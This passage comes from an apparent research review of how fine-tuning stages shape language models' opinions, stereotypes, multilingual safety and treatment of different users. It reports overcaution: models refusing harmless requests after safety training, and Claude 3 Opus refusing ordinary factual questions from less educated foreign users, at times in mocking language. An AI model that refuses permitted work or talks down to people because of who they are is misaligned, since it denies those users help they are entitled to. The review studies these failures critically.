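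Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the preference stage then does little. They trained on two common datasets. One, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, consists of human judgements, so their study is better evidence about human feedback than the three GPT-4-trained models in Ryan and colleagues' study. The other, UltraFeedback, uses judgements from GPT-4, and some of the effects of training on it were larger than "little" suggests. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with ordinary RLHF and 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO, though by only 1 point with DPO itself.

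The effects are mostly small, probably because the two answers in a typical pair take a similar position and differ mainly in style. If both answers support a policy, choosing between them teaches the model nothing about the policy. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by building pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. RLHF hardly changed it, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. The preference stage can therefore change opinions a great deal, but ordinary preference data seldom pair answers that take opposing positions.

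These experiments track positions on issues without comparing them with any group's answers, so they do not show whose opinions became better represented. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared models' answers with those of real people in 12 countries. Each prompt described a World Values Survey respondent and told the model to answer as that person. Ziaei then divided the spread of the model's answers by the spread of the respondents' answers, so a ratio of 1 means that both varied by the same amount.

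| Stage | Spread of answers relative to people | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

SFT again made the largest difference, taking disagreement from too high to far too low with almost no gain in accuracy. DPO restored only a small part of the lost disagreement. Some of SFT's apparent effect may come from the prompt format, because the base model received plain text and the other versions received a chat prompt. This doesn't affect the comparison between SFT and DPO, which both used the chat prompt. A model that always gave each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, better than all four versions.

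Ziaei also reports that a gap opened during training between Western, rich, democratic countries and the rest. Further DPO training on survey answers raised accuracy to 57.9% but widened the gap. The model then kept 70–87% of the real spread of opinion for the Western countries and 11% for Nigeria. Unlike ordinary preference data, the DPO training pairs set respondents' different answers directly against each other. These results measure how well the model imitates Nigerians, and a Nigerian asking it for advice might not notice a problem.

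### Safety across languages

Safety training can also protect users unequally if it teaches a model to decline dangerous requests only in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested this with 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. They also made harmless versions by replacing the dangerous words, to see whether models refused those too.

| Finished model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, average of translations |
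|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |

OLMo and Apertus, a Swiss model, gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English, but Llama gave fewer, so English speakers do not always get the safer answers. A developer who tested OLMo only in English would have missed this problem.

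Neuwinger and colleagues then gave several finished models additional safety training in many languages, with SFT followed by DPO. The percentages are averages across languages:

| Model | Unsafe answers: before → SFT → DPO | Harmless requests refused: before → SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
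| OLMo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |

SFT removed most of the unsafe answers but made all three models refuse more harmless requests. DPO then reversed some or all of that increase without bringing the unsafe answers back. The preference stage therefore had a considerable effect here, although it changes accuracy and opinions little in most of the other studies. One reason may be that the preference pairs came from each model's own answers after SFT, so they could target the mistakes SFT had introduced.

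In the models with the largest gaps between languages, the training narrowed those gaps. Languages missing from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. The refusal figures are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported in 2026 that pretraining and SFT together account for most of the safety-related properties of its Gemini models, though the team did not compare languages or extend the claim to other model families. SFT can also weaken safety in one language even when the training data contains no harmful examples. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a finished Gemma 3 4B model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after further training on harmless Portuguese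 data. The same kind of training in English had almost no effect on the model's safety in English.

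## Stereotypes before and after fine-tuning

In most of the comparisons so far, SFT changed accuracy and opinions more than preference fine-tuning did. The evidence on stereotypes is harder to interpret because the main studies seem to conflict. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender stereotypes became several times rarer in ChatGPT's replies after reinforcement learning. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) concluded that human feedback hides a model's prejudice against speakers of AAL without reducing it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training made one racial association stronger.

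### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

Eloundou and colleagues' name-swap test drew on 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT users and used names associated with women or men and with four racial groups. The gender results are more trustworthy than the race results because GPT-4o's ratings of stereotyping matched people's more closely for gender.

GPT-4o also scored GPT-4o mini's replies to random English prompts on nine qualities, including accuracy, clarity and tone. The scores did not differ significantly by gender or race. The finished model seems to serve users with different names about equally well, at least by another OpenAI model's scores.

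Harmful gender stereotypes were rare too. On random prompts, the net rate was below 1 in 1,000 pairs of replies. Stereotypes were most common when users asked for a story. On that task, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

The researchers compared four finished models with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. They used a random sample of chats and 18 types of task, chosen partly because they had shown bias. Harmful gender stereotypes were about 3 to 12 times rarer in the finished models. Based on a line fitted across tasks and models, the rate in the finished models was 21% of the rate in the earlier versions (95% interval 17% to 24%).

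This is the most direct evidence about the preference stage because the test starts from the SFT version, but it does not show whose preferences were responsible. Eloundou and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning "possibly" used human feedback, and that other measures taken after SFT may have contributed. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the prompts are private. The result is also a little surprising, since most of the dedicated reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested favour gender stereotypes.

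One example suggests how the fall might have happened. When asked "What is 44:4" before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini gave "Melissa" an answer about the ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" one about chromosomes in genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A single pair of replies proves little, but a name clearly has less chance to affect the reply when a model consistently gives one answer.

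RLHF can greatly reduce the net stereotype rate even if a user's name affects the odds of a response as much as before. Suppose a vague request for project ideas gets engineering projects 60% of the time under a man's name and 50% under a woman's, and teaching projects otherwise. The net stereotype rate is the difference, 10 percentage points. Now suppose the reward for engineering projects is 0.3 higher whoever asks, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of engineering by about 20 for both groups, so the shares become 96.8% and 95.3%. The net rate drops to 1.5 points, although the odds of engineering are still 1.5 times as high under a man's name as under a woman's.

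Users benefit from the smaller difference whatever its cause. But if this is the cause, the name should still visibly influence responses wherever no response earns a clearly higher reward. That would fit the higher rates for open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, provide indirect evidence that answers do converge during post-training. They had each released version of OLMo 3 7B make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. They counted the questions on which a single answer made up more than 65% of the replies:

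| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Questions with one dominant answer |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 17.8% |
| After SFT | 35.8% |
| After DPO | 46.2% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 51.5% |

These figures show that both SFT and DPO can make a model's answers more uniform. They are not evidence about stereotypes, because the questions involve no users, personas or social groups.

Nearly all of the increase came from favourite answers that depended on the wording of the question. The SFT version chose the number 42 in 73% of its replies to direct requests for a random number, but in only 13% of its replies to requests set in everyday situations, such as choosing a raffle ticket. Convergence could therefore make replies more equal across users' names without making them more equal across dialects, because writing in a dialect changes the wording of the request and swapping a name does not.

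### Stated race and dialect

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put a tweet in AAL, or its standard English translation, into an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives that could come next. For n pairs of tweets, the association of an adjective x with AAL is

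$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{AAL tweet } i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard English tweet } i)}.$$

A positive score means AAL makes the adjective more likely. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' racial stereotypes. The researchers used 2,019 translated pairs. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different topics.

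They call stereotypes triggered by dialect "covert". To measure "overt" stereotypes, they replaced the tweets in the prompt with the name of a race. In the models they tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the covert stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in the human studies. The models also decided hypothetical legal cases with a tweet as the only evidence, and chose to convict for 68.7% of AAL tweets and 62.1% of standard English ones. The speakers in these tests are third parties whom the model describes or judges, not users asking it for help.

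An earlier version of the article, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), gives full figures for the effect of human feedback. It compares OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). Favourability is the average rating, from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives most associated with the group. Strength measures how much more the model associates the group with the stereotypes recorded in 1933 than with other adjectives.

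| Measure | Cue | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability | Stated race | −0.22 | 1.05 | <0.001 |
| Favourability | AAL | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.6 |
| Strength | Stated race | 0.135 | −0.119 | <0.05 |
| Strength | AAL | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |

When the prompt stated that a person was Black, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". GPT-3.5's top adjectives for AAL were still "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious".

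Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap grew because the overt stereotypes became more favourable, and the data do not show that the covert ones got worse. If results from different prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the change in the strength of covert stereotypes runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 60%. The upper limit for the gain in covert favourability is about 0.55 points, compared with an overt gain of 1.27, so the data do rule out an equally large covert improvement.

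The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues say it does. GPT-3 is a base model, so the difference also reflects supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and any other changes between the two releases.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and annotators recognise and remove open racism but do not notice prejudice against a dialect. This is plausible, though they did not test it. Another possibility is that training prompts rarely ask a model to describe someone from a tweet. In that case the preference stage would do little to change the model's associations, much as Ryan and colleagues suggested for Starling's preferences among countries.

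Newer models still have these associations. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with an AAL version and a standard English version, on 12 traits from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally gave the AAL versions lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. Most of these differences were small or moderate, but they grew when the models rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by an average of 52%, and in the side-by-side ratings it scored the standard English tweets 3.31 for articulation and the AAL tweets 1.83. Other versions of Llama showed weaker effects in side-by-side ratings.

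Some of these traits can describe a text as well as its writer. One AAL tweet ends "nite nite" where its translation has "Night night", so a lower sophistication score could reflect informal spelling. The translations may also contain less swearing, the problem Harvey and colleagues identified, and this would affect rudeness ratings. But informality probably doesn't fully explain the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not account for the results.

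Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contrary to the earlier work. But the two tests are not equivalent. Hofmann and colleagues named a race in their overt prompts and included no dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to tweets written in AAL. The label's effect was also inconsistent, since it reduced the differences when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama rated tweets separately. Kondapally and colleagues tested no earlier versions of the models, so their study cannot show whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened these associations.

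### The words "black" and "white"

Sun and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on prompts adapted from psychological tests. In an explicit prompt, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In an implicit prompt, they gave it the same words and asked it to pair them. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence or for good and bad qualities. None of the prompts included a user, persona or described person.

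| Test | Unbiased score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The base model's scores may partly reflect guessing. On the explicit test, a model that answered at random could score about 50%, almost the same as the base model. On the implicit test, a model that guessed on 72% of prompts and followed the association on the rest would score 64%, while one that guessed on only 17% would score 91%. Some of the rise could therefore come from an existing association that became more visible as the model got better at the task.

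Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think that post-training teaches a model to avoid biased answers when it recognises that a prompt is about race, but also makes it less likely to recognise this in an ambiguous prompt. They tested the idea on the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. They recorded the model's internal activations for "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts.
2. They inserted these activations into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour.
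3. They subtracted the resulting shift towards "race" from the shift towards "color".

A positive score means that the model represents "black" and "white" more as colours than as races. The base model scored −0.022, close to an even balance. The tuned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). It scored −0.345 when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", so it could represent race when the context was clear.

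If the bias arises because the model fails to represent race, restoring the words' racial meaning should reduce it. When the researchers replaced the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", the tuned 8B model's biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Changes to early layers worked best, and changes after layer 18 had little or no effect, so an arbitrary disturbance to the model does not seem to explain the drop. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered the figure further, to 42.4%.

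The interventions are good evidence that the model's interpretation of the two words affects its answers, but weaker evidence about why post-training raised the 70B model's score. The tuned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so it did not show the contrast that the theory is meant to explain. The fine-tuning examples also included statements about racial disparities in the workplace, so they may have taught the model what to conclude about race as well as how to interpret the words.

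A more basic objection is that the tuned model may treat "black" and "white" as colours, in which case pairing "black" with "revolver" or "guilty" may not be a racial stereotype. Many guns are black, and English often uses darkness as a metaphor for wrongdoing. The results fit this reading, since stating that the words were colours left the tuned 70B model's score almost unchanged, at 93.6%, while replacing the words with names lowered it to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing.

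Sun and colleagues respond that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but less useful for predicting how a chatbot treats Black users, who are more likely to reveal their race through a name, a dialect or a direct statement than through an ambiguous colour word. For users whose names suggest their race, the 38.5% result is more relevant, and it shows no sign of the stereotype. However, it covers only the tuned model, so it does not show that post-training removed the stereotype.

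### How competent a model takes its users to be

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether a user's stated group changes how a model represents that user's expertise. They added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations and gave them to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

To measure expertise, they first averaged each model's internal activations for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for statements by beginners. The difference between the averages is a direction, e. A user's expertise score is how far the model's activations h point that way:

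$$E = \frac{h \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert}.$$

Pushing the activations along this direction made the models' replies more complex, as measured by a reading level based on sentence length, syllables and uncommon words.

In the tuned models, expertise scores varied with the user's gender, race and income, but reading levels hardly varied with gender or race. The hidden differences in expertise scores did not always follow stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had relatively high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

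Tuning mostly preserved the order of the groups' expertise scores in the base models. The tuned models' replies were simpler for users who said they had a low income than for those who said they had a high one, a gap the base models did not show. Simpler writing is not always worse, but a developer's income is no reason to change an explanation of code. Tuning also widened the differences between adults and children and between people with and without a college education, where some adjustment makes more sense. As in the other comparisons with base models, SFT could have caused any of these changes.

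Fuentes and Mueller also ran a hiring test with 111 résumés, though this test concerns third parties rather than users. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender.

### Cue, outcome and starting point

The tests differ in more ways than their conclusions suggest. None requires a model to play a persona, and only two of the tests that compare training stages concern users.

| Test | Whom it concerns | Cue | Versions compared | Change in bias |
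|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Users | Name | SFT and finished | Gender stereotypes fell to about a fifth |
| Hofmann and colleagues, overt | Third parties | Stated race | Base and finished | Fell |
| Hofmann and colleagues, covert | Third parties | AAL | Base and finished | No clear change |
| Sun and colleagues, explicit | Nobody | "Black" and "white" | Base and finished | Fell |
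| Sun and colleagues, implicit | Nobody | "Black" and "white" | Base and finished | Rose |
| Fuentes and Mueller, reading level | Users | Stated group | Base and finished | New gap by income |

The version of the model a study starts from affects which training stage its results can be attributed to. Only Eloundou and colleagues started after SFT, so theirs is the only result here that points to the preference stage. Claims that human feedback hides racism or increases implicit bias may describe the effects of SFT instead. The starting version cannot explain why overt and covert stereotypes changed differently, however, because Hofmann and colleagues measured both in the same two models. Sun and colleagues also ran their explicit and implicit tests on the same models.

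The difference in cues explains more of the disagreement. A model can ignore a name stored in a profile without losing anything it needs to answer the question, but it cannot ignore dialect in the same way because dialect is part of the text it has to interpret. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the text that introduced the profile described it as "not relevant to 99% of requests", so better instruction-following alone could have reduced that model's reaction to names.

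Training does not necessarily remove a model's reaction to a group, even when the group is stated openly. The income gap appeared in response to an explicit cue, and stated identities can also trigger refusals. Developers and annotators may overlook such reactions, just as Hofmann and colleagues suggest they overlook prejudice against a dialect. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by examining the training judgements.

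The choice of outcome also matters, because Eloundou and colleagues judged complete replies, whereas Hofmann and colleagues measured small shifts in probability. The covert strength of 0.187 for GPT-3.5 means that AAL made the stereotypical adjectives about 21% more likely relative to the others. A word with a 1% chance of coming next would then have a chance of about 1.2%. Few users would notice such a shift in a conversation, but it could change the model's answer in a forced choice between "convicted" and "acquitted". A model that passes the name test could therefore still fail the dialect test.

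The before-and-after comparison by Eloundou and colleagues covered only gender, while Hofmann and colleagues and Sun and colleagues studied race. None of them measured how the preference stage changes racial stereotypes in replies to users. Researchers could test this with an open model family that has a public SFT version, such as OLMo 3. They could give the versions before and after DPO the same requests under different names, with a stated race, and in AAL, and have people from each group judge the replies.

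## Refusals and answer quality in finished chatbots

A chatbot can treat users unequally without stereotyping them, by giving some of them wrong answers or no answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found both problems in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The paper appeared in conference proceedings only in March 2026, so readers could easily mistake its results for findings about current models.

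### Biographies before factual questions

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short first-person biography before each question and told the model to pick one of the listed answers. A reply that picked none counted as a refusal. In the main experiment, the biographies described four imagined users: a neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, a man from small-town Texas with little schooling, and a man from a Russian village with little schooling and imperfect English.

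On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated and non-native users than when given no user biography. On SciQ, Claude was clearly less accurate for the less educated users. Llama's drop was only marginally significant, and GPT-4's was not significant.

A further experiment used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and similar language but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

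| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
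| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's SciQ score fell mainly when a user's biography combined less education with being Iranian. Less education lowered the score by 25.5 points for the Iranian user, compared with 2.4 points for the American. GPT-4's score hardly changed with these biographies.

Llama's results do not fit the idea that models serve less privileged users worse. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least 11 points, and the score was almost as low with the educated American's biography as with the less educated Iranian's. On TruthfulQA, every biography raised its score. But Llama scored about 90% on SciQ with other biographies of educated Americans, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted from a real doctoral student's web page. The wording of a biography can therefore matter more than the group it describes. The significance tests do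 not account for this source of error because they treat the questions as the sample, and each group had only a few biographies.

The refusal rates, averaged over both tests, show a similar contrast between models:

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Foreign, more educated | Foreign, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 10.9% |
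| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Claude refused less educated foreign users about 7 percentage points more often than users with no biography, while no other chatbot's refusal rate rose by more than a fraction of a point for any group. Across five biographies of less educated Iranian and Chinese users, Claude's average accuracy was about 11 points lower than with no biography. Refusals probably explain much of this drop, because a refusal cannot count as a correct answer. Many of these users would therefore have received no answer rather than a false one.

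Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude declined to tell some less educated foreign users when ovulation usually occurs or what process nuclear power plants use, although it answered both questions correctly for everyone else.

In some of these replies, Claude wrote in broken English as if it were the villager or the mechanic, and talked about its own lack of schooling. It may have taken the biography as a character to play, one who would not know the answer. This explanation does not appear in the paper. Other replies clearly addressed the user, including one that declined because the terminology seemed outside his life experience. Both kinds are poor service, but only the second shows a model withholding an answer because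 of who is asking.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models caricature people and that their biographies, mostly written by a model, may have exaggerated the results. The biographies based on a real student's page produced smaller effects. With these, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences by country, and Claude's accuracy for the Iranian students fell by 2 to 6 points. But those students were all highly educated, and the researchers could not find suitable real biographies of less educated people, so nobody knows how much of the 10.9% refusal rate would remain with realistic biographies.

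### Stated identity and dialect

The Russian villager both described himself and wrote in imperfect English, so the experiment cannot separate what a user states from how the user writes. Haq and Saldías varied these separately. They took 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion or politics, and asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B for a one-sentence response to each. In three versions of the request, the user stated an identity and a job as a sales executive. In the others, the instruction was in AAL, Singlish or standard English, with no biography. This produced over 24,000 usable responses. Qwen never refused, so the refusal rates come from Gemma alone:

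| Group | Identity stated, in standard English | No biography, in the group's variety of English |
|---|---|---|
| Black / AAL | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White / standard English | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean / Singlish | 18.8% | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that stating a Black identity makes the model refuse more often, while using dialect bypasses its safety training. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for this model and this request, because the Black and White biographies differed in one word and their refusal rates differed by 8 percentage points.

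The second claim is much weaker, because the dialect requests also left out the biography. They should be compared with the standard English requests that had no biography. Gemma refused 119 of 2,201 requests in AAL and 100 in standard English, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the fall in the refusal rate from 28.9% to 5.4% seems to come from dropping the biography. Only Singlish lowered the refusal rate, and that could be due to the wording of its single template.

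Nearly all these refusals were requests for the rest of the prompt, so Gemma may have treated the sentence openings as unfinished messages. An introduction followed by a plea for help may have made this more likely. This would not explain why the word "Black" added 8 points. The user has to go through an extra round of conversation to get the same help.

Haq and Saldías also found that responses to dialect were less cautious. They used a classifier to estimate how negatively each response portrayed its subject, then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. When users stated their identity, responses to Black and Singaporean users were slightly less negative than those to White users, by 0.005 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. But responses to dialect were more negative than responses to standard English, by 0.006 for AAL and 0.016 for Singlish.

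Few users would notice differences this small. Haq and Saldías also mislabel one of their examples. They present a blunt sentence about a former congressman's conviction as a response to dialect, but their appendix lists it as Qwen's response to the standard English request. They call the effect of dialect a "jailbreak", a term that usually means getting a model to help with something dangerous. All their requests were harmless, so the experiment provides no evidence that dialect makes models more likely to help with dangerous ones.

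### Requests about a group

Some research on unequal refusals concerns who a request targets rather than who makes it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for requests to demean a group, filled in each with 41 different groups, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Refusing is the right response to these prompts, so a group with a lower refusal rate is less well protected.

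The models refused most reliably when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and least when the target was American, Canadian, French, Taoist or male. The comparisons were statistically significant, except for gender in GPT-4o. Llama wrote the requested text about twice as often as the other models.

When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a group that models often protected with one that models seldom protected, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the better protected group. For example, mentioning a transgender person often made a model much more likely to refuse requests about a nationality that it otherwise protected less.

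None of this shows how the models treat Mexican or Muslim users, although unequal protection and unequal service might share a cause. If training makes a model more likely to refuse whenever a message mentions certain groups, the model would produce fewer insults about those groups but also refuse more harmless requests from members who mention their identity. Gemma's extra refusals for Black users are consistent with this. Testing it would require harmful and harmless requests about each group, and the same harmless requests from its members.

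### Refusals across languages

Neuwinger and colleagues found that some models give more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports especially large gaps between English and Somali, based on 100 harmful requests in each language:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% |
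| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% |

These are older, fairly small models. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), the newer GPT-5.4 mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests in every tested combination of English, Spanish and Chinese. But developers have far more training text in Spanish and Chinese than in Somali, so the result does not show that newer models have closed the Somali gap.

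Wrongful refusals seem to be rare, at least for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports explicit refusal rates for open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, or roughly six and eight refusals out of about 400 answers per language. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Refusal rates do not measure whether the answers were correct, and a confident wrong answer in Zulu could do more harm than a refusal.

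A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but this does not lead to a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) presents evidence for the second explanation. In languages with little training text, the models refused harmful requests less often, but their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. The separation was weaker than in English, though, and models do not necessarily use the patterns that researchers find in their activations. If the second explanation is right, pretraining gave the models a concept of harm that works in many languages, but safety training connected it to refusal mainly in a few.

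### Evidence on newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test on models released in 2026. The closest work concerns imperfect English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another language model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

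More fluent requests got better responses. Each one-level increase in one aspect of fluency, on a four-level scale, was associated with a quality score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a score about 0.21 points higher. The responses contained few spelling or grammar mistakes even when the request had many, but they tended to copy the request's poor organisation and limited vocabulary.

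Zhou and colleagues conclude that these models put non-native speakers at a disadvantage. They are probably right, but their experiment may overstate the effect. One aspect of fluency was content, and its lowest level called for vague ideas, so some of the less fluent requests may simply have contained less information. Among requests with similar meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still went with better responses, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. This looks more like the ordinary difficulty of answering an unclear request than a reaction to foreign-sounding English. The disfluent English was also machine-generated, and the ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

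*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including current ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks with different simulated users, in subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. How well the models completed the tasks and how well they met the user's needs both varied with the user, and models that did well at the tasks did not always meet the user's needs. The simulated users differed in habits such as how much they disclosed or how much explanation they wanted, so the results are not evidence of gaps between demographic groups. The design would suit a test of such gaps because, in five of the six subjects, every simulated user continued from the same opening question and first reply, so the conversations diverged only once the user's own messages began.

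Audits with real dialect speakers are also scarce. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) improves on invented sentences by starting from real tweets in AAL and asking annotators whether they speak it. But tweets are not requests for help, and Harvey and colleagues argue that the text in an audit should suit the chatbot's actual use. This is another reason to collect requests from dialect speakers.

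Developers could run such tests on each model version and report the results by user group in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

### Whether human raters caused the pattern

An audit of a finished model cannot show which training stage caused a gap between user groups, even when the gap is in refusals. Developers teach models to refuse in post-training, but a difference in how often a model refuses each group can still come from pretraining.

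Suppose a model gives each request a risk score and refuses if the score exceeds a fixed limit. If scores for harmless questions follow a normal distribution and the limit is 1.8 standard deviations above the average, the model refuses 3.6% of them. A biography that raises the average score by 0.57 standard deviations raises the refusal rate to 10.9%. These rates match Claude's, but there is no evidence that Claude works this way. The biography might raise the score because of associations in web text, while the limit might come from post-training. In that case, the base model would show no gap in refusals because it would have no limit.

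Low refusal rates can be misleading. If developers in the same example raise the limit to 2.3 standard deviations, the refusal rates drop to 1.1% and 4.2%. The gap shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.1, although the biography affects the score as much as before. Newer models that almost never refuse medical questions may therefore still respond differently depending on who is asking, and the difference could appear in the content or tone of their answers.

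Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that RLHF played a large part, and they suggest two ways it could have, though they tested neither. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their own mistaken beliefs, which would teach models to give less accurate answers to less educated users. RLHF may also discourage models from answering people they might misinform.

The suggestion about raters needs a further assumption. A reward model has no information about who rated an answer, so poorly informed raters who reward false answers to ordinary prompts should make the chatbot less accurate for everyone. To become less accurate only for less educated users, it would have to learn from prompts that reveal the raters' education, or from raters who deliberately favoured simpler or more evasive answers for such users. GPT-4 also went through RLHF but almost never refused these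 users, so RLHF does not inevitably produce Claude's pattern.

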